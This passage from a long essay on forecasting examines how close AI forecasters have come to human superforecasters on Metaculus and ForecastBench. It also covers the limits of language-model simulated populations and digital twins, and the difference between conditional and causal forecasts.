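Yan and Rahal are right that no study can show an outcome to be inherently unpredictable, but they go too far in suggesting that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future". A forecaster can use only information that exists before the event and that an instrument can collect. With full medical records, a machine might have given Bella's father a higher risk of dying, but that risk would probably still have been small. Nobody knows how high the ceiling on accuracy would be with the best information a superintelligence could gather,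 but there is no reason to think it is close to perfect prediction.

### Telling missing data from chance

Researchers can learn more about where the errors come from, even if they can never prove that the remaining error is due to chance. The simplest check is to train the same model on more families. Suppose its R² is 0.150 with 1,000 families, 0.175 with 2,000 and 0.1875 with 4,000. Each doubling adds half as much as the last, so if that pattern continues, the R² will level off at 0.20. Getting beyond that would require a better method or a new kind of information.

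Yan and Rahal recommend varying the information as well, by adding, removing and remeasuring variables to see how quickly the error falls. If a new source, such as medical records or recorded conversations, predicts the errors of the best existing model, those errors came partly from missing data. If it doesn't, the errors are a little more likely to be due to chance, though the researchers may have added the wrong source.

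Interviews would be much stronger evidence if they took place before the outcome. Researchers could interview nine-year-olds and their teachers, seal their predictions of which children would do better or worse than the model predicted, and open them six years later. Accurate predictions would show that the survey had missed something people already knew. A second forecast at age 14 would show how much of the error came from events after age nine, such as a death in the family.

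The reliability of the outcome measure also needs checking. If children report their grades twice and the two reports have a correlation of only 0.8, a forecast of a single report can't be expected to have an R² above about 0.8. Charles's grades over several years would have been a fairer target than his grades from one term in the basement.

The most direct test for crowds would be to repeat Music Lab and record each visitor's past listening and time of arrival. If a model could use these records to predict which songs would win in each world, much of what looked like luck in 2006 was due to missing data. If its predictions were no better than those based on the songs alone, the case for chance would be much stronger.

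## AI forecasters against the best human forecasters

Comparing very different forecasters on the same questions is another way to look for a ceiling on accuracy. If people and machines work differently but make errors of the same size, much of that error may be due to chance. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts that the experts did barely better than random guessing. Tetlock later found a small group of people who forecast much better and called them superforecasters. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems had roughly caught up with them.

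### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster usually combines a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, with a scaffold, a program that guides it through the research. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it estimated a 7% chance and listed 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%.

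Most of these systems follow similar steps:

1. *Research.* The model searches for news and data, reads what it finds and decides what to look up next. In one test that *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites, a system's Brier score became 3.6 times worse without search.
2. *Reasoning.* The forecasting website Metaculus instructs its own bots to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes. It also tells them to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.
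3. *Combining.* The system makes several estimates, often with different models, and may take the median. If five runs give 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 30%, the forecast is 7%, and the one odd run does no harm.
4. *Recalibration.* A formula fitted to past questions corrects forecasts that are regularly too cautious or too bold. For example, it might raise the odds to the power 1.5. A forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, then becomes odds of 8 to 1, or 89%.

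According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the choice of model matters most, but a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models. In autumn 2025, the five best scaffolds added between 5 and 11 points per question on Metaculus's scale, while new models were adding about 0.9 points a month.

The main advantage of these systems over people is how much they can read. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

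### Questions that nobody can look up

Testing an AI model on past events is easy but risky, because it may have learned the outcomes in training. Telling it to pretend it doesn't know them doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models only pretended not to know. The two main tests therefore use questions whose answers don't exist yet.

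ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, has two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions ask how figures such as share prices or counts of armed clashes will change. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, explains that each round has 250 of each kind, and that forecasters see the market's price as it stood ten days before their answers are due.

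ForecastBench reports results on the Brier Index, where higher is better, after adjusting for how hard the questions were. On a market question, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If an AI gives 80% to an event that happens and the market gave it 70%, the adjusted error is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative adjusted error means the AI beat the market.

Metaculus sets a team of bots against ten professional forecasters, or Pros, who have excelled on its site. Both teams answer the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

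100 × ln(*b*/*p*),

where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 75%, the bots score about −22.

### From 20 points behind to level

The first five results below come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The sixth, published on 1 December, comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

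| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.25% less. Wilson reports that the second gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies the rough interval in the table, so the true gap could be anywhere from the bots being six points behind the Pros to six points ahead.

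Individual people still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. The bot team consists of the ten best bots. Combining them helps, but adding weaker bots doesn't. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

ForecastBench shows a similar rise. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still outperformed every AI model, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions. A few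 weeks later, Harford found that the index scored superforecasters at 68.9, the best AI at 68.8 and ordinary people at 62.8.

In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). De Neufville considers such tournaments closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons, so the win is weaker evidence than the tests against the Pros.

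### Old human forecasts and visible prices

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity claim. It points out that the human scores on ForecastBench come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which are more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that the comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Metaculus's results, which also point to near parity, deserve more trust because its Pros and bots answer the same questions in the same season.

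Much of the apparent skill of many AI systems may come from the people who set the market prices. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who copied the price shown would score 70.9 on market questions. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it.

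Cassi's system and the superforecasters are probably exceptions, because each beat the price by a margin that luck alone would rarely produce. Dominus argues that testing these two separately is fair, since others had singled them out beforehand.

### Passing the human level, or stuck at it?

In a 2025 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In the passage that Alexander quotes, they argue that most of the remaining error is irreducible and that people are already close to the limit. AI has since matched people but not clearly outperformed them, so the prediction still stands. Neither test checks the prediction directly, because both mix geopolitical questions with questions about business, sport and science. According to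 Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters think AI is weaker on geopolitics, where data are sparse.

AI may be passing the human level on its way up, as it did in chess, or people and machines may both be near the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. Their scores fit either explanation. A perfect forecaster would get an index of about 68.9 if every event had a true chance of 11% or 89%, but a mediocre one could get the same index on events whose outcomes would have been almost certain with better research.

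Some evidence suggests that the ceiling is higher than the current scores. If teams of superforecasters beat individuals, the individuals can't have been at the limit. De Neufville also lists flaws in AI forecasters that engineers could probably fix, such as trouble reading some web pages. The bots gained only about one point between spring and summer, after gaining nearly 19 over the previous year, but a single season is too short to show that progress has stopped. Even a lasting stall could occur below the ceiling, because systems that rely on human prices and news reports may stay near the human level however high the ceiling is.

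Comparing errors at different time horizons would help separate the two readings. If an AI could forecast elections a year ahead as accurately as the best people do six months ahead, people would be missing something already knowable, and their accuracy would be below the ceiling. If the errors matched at every horizon, a shared limit would be more plausible. The questions in Metaculus's spring test all had answers within about five months, so they provide little evidence about longer forecasts.

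Another test is whether forecasting error keeps falling as models are trained with more computing. *Forecasting AI Forecasting* describes an early ForecastBench trend in which accuracy rose with the logarithm of training computation. The trend line reached the superforecasters' level at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, with a wide uncertainty range of about 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁸. If larger models continue along the line past that level, people were not near the ceiling. If accuracy levels off there, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, especially if better information doesn't help the models either.

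Profits could show whether an AI forecasts better than the market. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Someone making fair bets without any skill would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this, so among a million such bettors we would expect at most about 17 to succeed. Luck is less likely here because the founder's company, Preseen, also had a bot that came second in Metaculus's spring tournament for bots. But the profits may have come from careless bettors, who are easier to beat than the best human forecasters. Steady profits in large markets full of professionals would be much stronger evidence.

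Alexander expects us to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. The answer may depend on the kind of question. Human forecasters could be close to the limit of what can be predicted about next week's interest rate decision, but far from it for an election in a country that few of them follow.

### Forecasts of AI progress have been too low

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In early summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and only one had been solved at the time.

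On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI model Claude, announced a proof of a second, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines long (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026), and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

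This one miss could be bad luck. But the result supports a forecast of 50% ten times as strongly as it supports the forecast that was made, and the other misses Alexander describes are in the same direction. The misses are not fully independent, since one unexpectedly fast year can make many forecasts wrong at once.

The usual forecasting methods may partly explain the error. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 26 years, which suggests a chance of about 4% a year, close to the forecast. Metaculus's instruction to favour the status quo would push a bot in the same direction. Relying on past rates and favouring the status quo work well when the world changes slowly, but fail when the thing being forecast is speeding up. People and AI systems that share these habits will make the same mistake, so their agreement can't show that they have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy.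 Alexander notes that AI experts have sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters, which suggests that part of the error was avoidable.

Trend lines did better on the question of when AI would match superforecasters. In autumn 2025 the election forecaster Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend in its graph and got November 2026, and it announced likely parity only four months before that date. But a trend line can't show what a new capability will be used for, which a forecast of jobs, elections or wars in 2035 would need to include.

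## Populations of simulated people

The AI forecasters in the last section answer questions about society directly. A language model can also answer as each of thousands of imaginary people, and a researcher can add up the replies. Such a simulated population copies society person by person, using what the model has learned from text about how different people think and behave rather than an exact record of anyone's brain. Social scientists often call the replies *silicon samples*.

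### From a census line to a long interview

Each simulated person starts as a *persona*, a description that goes into the model's instructions. Suppose a town council wants to know how many residents would use a new bus route. A researcher describes a 67-year-old retired nurse who lives alone and doesn't drive, adds the route and the fare, and asks the model whether this woman would take the bus. The researcher repeats this for 1,000 personas whose ages, incomes and households match the town's. If 230 of the replies are yes, the forecast is 23%. A persona can be a line of demographic facts, as here, or include a real person's survey answers or a long interview transcript.

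It is hard to match the personas to a real town. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) points out that large public sources such as the US census mainly give totals for single characteristics, without showing how the characteristics combine. If half of a town's adults are over 50 and half own their homes, it could be that every homeowner is over 50, or that none is. Whoever builds the personas has to guess the combinations, and the guess affects the forecast.

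The personas in the bus example don't interact. To study rumours, fashions or panics, programmers turn each persona into an agent with a memory that reads and responds to what other agents write. One agent's mistake can then mislead others, so a model that predicts separate answers well may still simulate a crowd badly. Most of the good evidence is about how well models predict separate answers.

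### A thousand people and their copies

The best-known test is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), revised in 2026 with a newer model. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants then filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

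The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 varying amounts of information about each person and had it predict that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly | Divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
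| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

An earlier version of the study became famous for a figure of 85%, which is a score on the scale in the last column, not the share of answers that were right. The scale makes weak methods look better than they are, because guessing the most common answer for everyone scores 75%. A fairer measure is how far a simulation improves on that guess, as a share of the improvement needed to match people's consistency in repeating their own answers. Simulations based on demographic facts achieve about 5% of that improvement, those based on an interview achieve half, and those based on an interview and survey answers achieve two-thirds.

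A forecaster can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Someone who would answer yes nine times out of ten gives the same answer twice only 82% of the time, but a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time.

The model is unlikely to have seen these people's answers in training, because the researchers collected the answers themselves. It may well have learned how Americans answered earlier rounds of the survey, but that would not have helped much. The most common answers from the 2022 round matched these people's answers only 56.3% of the time on the 132 questions that allowed a comparison. In their interviews, participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten.

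Interviews and surveys also improved predictions of personality, but not of behaviour in the economic games, where players decided whether to share money or cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with an interview and survey answers, 0.27 with demographic facts, and 0.28 for a forecast that everyone would make the average choice. The simulated players' choices were too close to those that would earn them the most. This is a serious weakness for predicting society, which depends on what people do as well as what they say they think.

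### Digital twins with a correlation of 0.2

A simulation of one person is often called a digital twin. In 2025 Tianyi Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies, whose results could not have been in the model's training data, on an American panel and on twins built from the panel members' earlier answers to hundreds of questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only about 0.2, which corresponds to 4% of the variance. The detailed personal data helped the twins rank people but did little to improve predictions of exact answers or of averages.

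Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between this result and the interview result. Opinions about religion and politics follow fairly closely from other things people say about themselves, while a reaction to an unfamiliar product or experiment may not.

Park and colleagues reproduced one of the failures that Peng's team had found. Simulations built from demographic facts resembled a generic American more than the person they were meant to represent. They matched a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time, but matched the person only 61% of the time. Simulations that used an interview and survey answers matched the uninformed simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

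More detail about real people has improved predictions of their attitudes, with diminishing returns. A random fifth of the interview transcript gave 67.1% accuracy and about three-quarters of the full interview's improvement over always guessing the most common answer. The information also mattered more than the language model. A standard statistical method, trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, reached 72.6% without a language model. Unlike that method, the language model can attempt a question nobody has answered yet.

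### Predicting the results of experiments

Averages over many people should be easier to predict than individual answers. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants. In a typical experiment, some participants read a message and others don't, and the message's effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. The researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answer as members of both groups and compared the simulated effects with 476 real ones. The correlation was 0.85, at least as high as that of human forecasters. For unpublished experiments, which GPT-4 could not have read about, the correlation was 0.90.

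A model can rank effects well enough to produce a high correlation and still get their sizes wrong. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that in the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. If a message changes the minds of 3% of people and the model predicts 6%, the error is 3 percentage points, the same as if it had predicted no effect. Halving every prediction would fix this, but only someone who could compare the predictions with real experiments would know to do that. The most accurate forecasts combined the model's predictions with those of people.

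The right correction also differs between sets of experiments. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2 when given demographic facts and 4.9 when given an interview and survey answers. The number of participants an experiment needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so a researcher who relied on the simulations given interviews and survey answers could recruit about 24 times too few people.

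Models are worse at predicting how people's reactions will differ. *The AI interviewer* cites a repeat of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. In an interaction, one factor changes the effect of another, as when a tax rebate raises spending among poor households but not rich ones. Simulating a varied population is worthwhile largely because of such differences.

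In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur in *Nature*. They took an existing language model and trained it further on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than established psychological models did, which is a harder standard than doing better than a guess of the most common choice. But the training data included other people's choices in the same experiments, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new tasks. Binz and colleagues also ran tests on new tasks and found that Centaur could predict choices in some unfamiliar situations. Choices in laboratory tasks still differ greatly from decisions about marriage, work or war.

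### The projects of 2026

Several companies already sell simulated people. Simile, whose founders include Joon Sung Park, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* ("AI begins to predict humans", 2026) describes 400,000 digital twins that Simile built for the pharmacy chain CVS to study how to get patients to take their medicine. The interview study is good evidence that such twins can predict attitudes, but taking a pill every day is behaviour, so the poor results in the economic games are a reason for caution.

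Aaru, a rival worth nearly $1 billion, builds its populations quickly from public and licensed data instead of long interviews. Huxiu reports that it reproduced a complex survey by the consulting firm EY in a day, with closely matching results. But EY had already finished the survey, and Huxiu notes that reproducing past results is different from predicting future ones. Aaru wrongly forecast the result of the 2024 US presidential election. One miss in a close race is weak evidence against a method, but the forecast is a more informative test than the survey match because the outcome was not yet known.

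*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest project, which has 8.3 billion personas, about one for every person alive. Each persona combines up to 1,290 attributes. Computers generated many of them from a network of probabilities in which, for example, a persona's region and first language change the odds that it speaks good English. Others come from sources such as biographies, product reviews and surveys.

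The tests consisted of 18,189 trials, or one for every 456,000 personas in this population. In a separate check of 400 trials, the agents behaved as their descriptions required 91.5% of the time. So an agent described as impatient will usually act impatiently, but the check does not show that impatient people would do the same thing in its situation.

### Half a billion households in Hong Kong

In *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Hong Kong compared a simulation of households with simple baselines and with real spending. They built 500 million household personas from survey data on income, debts, assets and attitudes, and trained a small model, YN-mini, on 2.9 million examples to make financial choices for these households. On survey answers it had not trained on, YN-mini was right 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for always giving the most common answer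 to each question. The profiles do contain useful information, because giving the model a different respondent's profile lowered its accuracy below that baseline. But even with the correct profiles, the model beat the baseline by only about three points.

YN-mini then made choices for 12 million of the households, each of which could postpone a purchase or borrow half or all of the price. Raising both the price and the credit limit from 20,000 to 30,000 yuan increased average spending over a year by 2,887 yuan. Like Forrester's world model, this calculation shows what follows from its assumptions, and no real households faced the same choice. Some of the details are hard to believe. All 2,364,307 households whose decision makers were 65 or older postponed the purchase under both conditions. In a smaller version of the exercise, a similar change raised spending by 17,148 yuan when the instructions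 were in English but by only 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese.

The team tested its models on 1,060 urban households around the time of a Chinese tax cut in October 2018. The simplest forecast is that each household's spending will stay the same. The team's best model, which is larger than YN-mini, had an average error 2% smaller than that forecast's. However, it predicted average spending of 79,746 yuan, almost 20% below the true figure of 99,301. YN-mini, the model used for the 12 million households, had an error 38% larger than the simple forecast's. Even the 2% advantage is uncertain, because the team has not ruled out that some of these households appeared in the data used to develop its models.

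A much smaller European project did somewhat better against its baselines without interviewing anyone. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a model that can run on a laptop on survey questions it had not trained on. To match the real pattern of answers, 4.5% of its simulated answers would have had to change, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for using the national result. On questions of a new kind, 4.7% of its answers would have had to change, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 working from a few examples.

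Interviews help because they add facts about real people, which randomly generated attributes such as hobbies do not, however many personas have them. Neither the number of personas nor the number of invented attributes explains these results.

### Why 8.3 billion personas can be worth 156 people

Shared errors don't average out, just as shared influences didn't in the earlier calculation about crowds. Most simulated populations run on a single language model, so its mistakes about people in general appear in every persona.

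Suppose the public is evenly split on a question and the model makes every persona slightly too likely to say yes, so that its average is off by *b*. With *N* personas, the expected squared error is roughly

*b*² + 0.25/*N*.

Adding personas shrinks only the second term. If *b* is 4 percentage points, the typical error is 4.3 points with 1,000 personas and 4.0 with 8.3 billion. A truly random sample of 156 real people would also have a typical error of 4.0 points, since 0.25/156 is about 0.04². Real polls have shared errors too, because some kinds of people refuse to answer, but interviewing real people can reveal something that no model has learned.

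*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of dealing with such errors. One is to improve the prompts and the model until the simulated answers seem interchangeable with human ones, which may be enough for exploring ideas. The other is to ask some real people the same questions and use their answers to correct the simulation statistically, which can give valid estimates under stated assumptions.

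The second method saves more when each twin tracks its person more closely. If the correlation between their answers is *r* and simulated answers are almost free, the best correction reduces the number of real people needed by a fraction *r*². A correlation of 0.7 would save about half of the interviews. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.2, which would save only 4% and might not cover the cost of the computing.

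### Personas that are too much alike

A simulated population can have the right average and still be too uniform. In the study by Park and colleagues, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70% of the real figure when the model was given demographic facts, and 87% when it was given an interview and survey answers. The simulated answers were also too strongly correlated with each other. The average correlation between two of a person's answers was 0.12 for real people, 0.36 for the demographic simulations and 0.21 for those using interviews and survey answers. Real people hold odd combinations of views, but a model that knows someone's party tends to infer their other views from it.

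Missing variety matters most for events that a few unusual people start. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve and only people more than two standard deviations above the average will join an illegal protest. That is 2.3% of the real population. If the standard deviation among the simulated people is 70% of the real one, only 0.2% of them will join, less than a tenth of the real share. At 87%, the share is still less than half the real one.

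### When simulated people meet

*Generative Agents* (2023) put 25 agents into Smallville, a small virtual town, for two simulated days. One agent planned a Valentine's Day party and another decided to run for mayor. At the end, the researchers asked every agent what it had heard. Thirteen of the 25 knew about the party and eight knew about the candidate. Of the agents' 453 claims to know about one another, only six were invented. The experiment showed that news can spread plausibly among agents, but the researchers had no matching real town to compare the results with.

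Later simulations have been far larger. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* mentions OASIS, which ran up to a million agents on imitation social networks. The paper itself found that persona-prompted agents had a modest but genuine ability to predict people's reactions on social media. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, James He, Felix Wallis and colleagues (2024) found that in a simulated online society of 33,299 chatbots, communities formed around a shared language and, among the bots that mostly used English, around similar posts. People also seek out others like themselves, but reproducing this general tendency falls far short of predicting which communities will form or what they will do. James He works for Artificial Societies, a company that sells this kind of simulation.

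A further problem is that agents may start to behave alike in long runs. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns of this after finding that an agent's original character fades as its memory fills with later events. Even if each conversation moves an agent's opinion only 1% of the way towards the group's average, just 13% of the original spread is left after 200 conversations. Real groups also converge, but at a rate that depends on the people rather than on how a program stores memories.

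The choice of language model may strongly affect how a simulated society develops. Huxiu describes an experiment by the company Emergence AI with five worlds of ten agents each, four running on different companies' models and one on a mixture. Some worlds soon fell into disorder or slowly collapsed because the agents cooperated too little, while others developed fairly stable government. But each world had only ten agents, and the Music Lab experiment showed that even identical worlds can diverge. Repeating each world many times would show how much of the difference came from the models. If most of it did, the results would be evidence about the models more than about human society.

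### Recht's doubts and the developers' replies

Recht, who also criticised Forrester's simulations, accepts that language models can be excellent at prediction. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026) he mentions new work by the economist Eva Vivalt in which language models predicted the results of randomised trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. He mainly objects to treating simulated answers as a measurement of opinion. We can check a forecast of a candidate's vote against the ballots, whether or not the forecaster talked to anyone. The share of people who would support the candidate today is much vaguer, and a model doesn't measure it just by predicting the ballots well.

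Recht also complains that simulated people show no diversity within the categories researchers invent for them, so that all computer science professors in their forties with blogs, for example, seem to think alike. He isn't sure whether the models or the questions are to blame. The Pew Research Center compared simulated samples with real ones in September 2026 and found that they differed, but Recht questions why we should trust online panel answers either.

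The results from Park and colleagues partly address the complaint about diversity, since interviews and survey answers together restored more than half of the missing spread. They don't address the objection about measurement, because the interviews and surveys are measurements of real people, which the simulation extends to new questions. That extension may go wrong on a subject nobody had heard of when the interviews took place.

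Li, Hao and colleagues, who developed MatrAIx, offer a different defence. They argue that a simulation can be useful without being accurate, because an imperfect but varied population can still expose faults in a product before its release. This is convincing for product testing. If a simulated customer can't find the privacy settings in an app, the developer can open the app and look, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. A forecast of how many customers will leave after a price rise can't be checked so quickly.

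Yuexing Hao, one of the project's founders, told Huxiu that the interesting part is how a persona reaches a decision, not just whether it accepts a more expensive bottle of Coca-Cola. But the reasoning is harder to verify than the decision. A shop can raise the price, ideally in a field trial, and count the bottles it sells, but the reasons come from a model playing a customer who doesn't exist. Bickley warns that such explanations can be plausible but reflect patterns in text more than the causes of anyone's behaviour.

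## Testing a prediction before acting on it

A good record of predicting events doesn't establish that a forecaster can predict the effects of an action. For example, patients in intensive care die far more often than other hospital patients because they are already very ill when they arrive. A forecaster can use this difference to predict deaths fairly well, but closing the intensive care unit would cause more deaths. AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters at predicting events, but a government choosing a policy needs to know what the policy would change.

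### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event, given that another happens. A causal forecast predicts what difference an action would make, all else being equal. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example of how much the two can differ. It asked Claude Opus 5 about a US law to pause the training of the most advanced AI systems before the end of 2026. The model put the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages at about 62% if the law passed and 8% if it didn't.

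The model gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing. In its explanation, Congress would pass the law only after a severe shock, which would itself make large damages likely. That shock, rather than the pause, would explain why the forecast probability of a disaster was nearly eight times as high with a pause.

Both figures could arise even if a pause reduced the danger. Imagine 10,000 equally likely futures, with made-up numbers.

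| | Futures | Chance of disaster | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, pause | 130 | 70% | 91 |
| Shock, no pause | 150 | 80% | 120 |
| No shock, pause | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| No shock, no pause | 9,700 | 7% | 679 |

Disaster occurs in 92 of the 150 futures with a pause, or 61%, and in 799 of the 9,850 without one, or 8%. Yet the pause lowers the risk whether or not there is a shock. To find its overall effect, we leave the shocks as they are and change only the law. There would be 280 × 0.70 + 9,720 × 0.05 = 682 disasters if every future had a pause, and 904 if none did. The causal forecast is that a pause would cut the risk from 9.0% to 6.8%.

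Alexander suggests that an AI could get from conditional forecasts to causal ones by forecasting the outcome under every combination of a list of conditions, then comparing futures that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast one by one, but an AI could do it. The method works if the list includes everything important that affects both the action and the outcome. A forecaster who left out the shock could still be badly misled. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no studies of how well it works.

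FutureSearch instead tells its system to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome of each option. It expects this to work only when one person will decide soon, has supplied the relevant facts and can't easily reverse the decision. That describes a grant-maker but not a legislature. The company judges the method mainly by reading the system's reasoning. This is weak evidence, because nobody sees what would have happened without the grant.

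### Replaying a game with one thing changed

History happens only once, so we can't observe what would have happened under a different choice. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) asks AI models how catastrophic risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

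To measure this ability, researchers at the institute use Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, in which rival civilisations found cities, make treaties and fight. They can load a saved game, change one thing and let the game run on. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) describes two such changes, giving a civilisation 500 extra gold and switching its government to a republic. AI models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast its later state, with and without being told of the change. Knowing about the change improved each of the nine models' average Brier scores, but only by 0.01 to 0.06. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.360 after the switch to a republic, worse than answering 50% every time. These were small pilots, and the game's rule-based players are much simpler than people.

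A larger study with the same short title, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. The researchers ran each of eight saved games 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a civilisation lost its lead in 300 of the runs, the true chance was 30%, so they could compare a forecast with that chance instead of with a single outcome. They asked 24 models for forecasts, revealed one fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilisation had lost three cities, and asked again.

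When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. Forecasts were typically off from the true chance by about 34 percentage points. A simple forecast based on results from other games, without the fact, was off by about 25.

This is only weak evidence that conditions make questions harder to answer, because the models did just as badly on ordinary Freeciv questions. The models also ran on their lowest reasoning setting where it could be chosen, and were given a written report instead of the full saved game.

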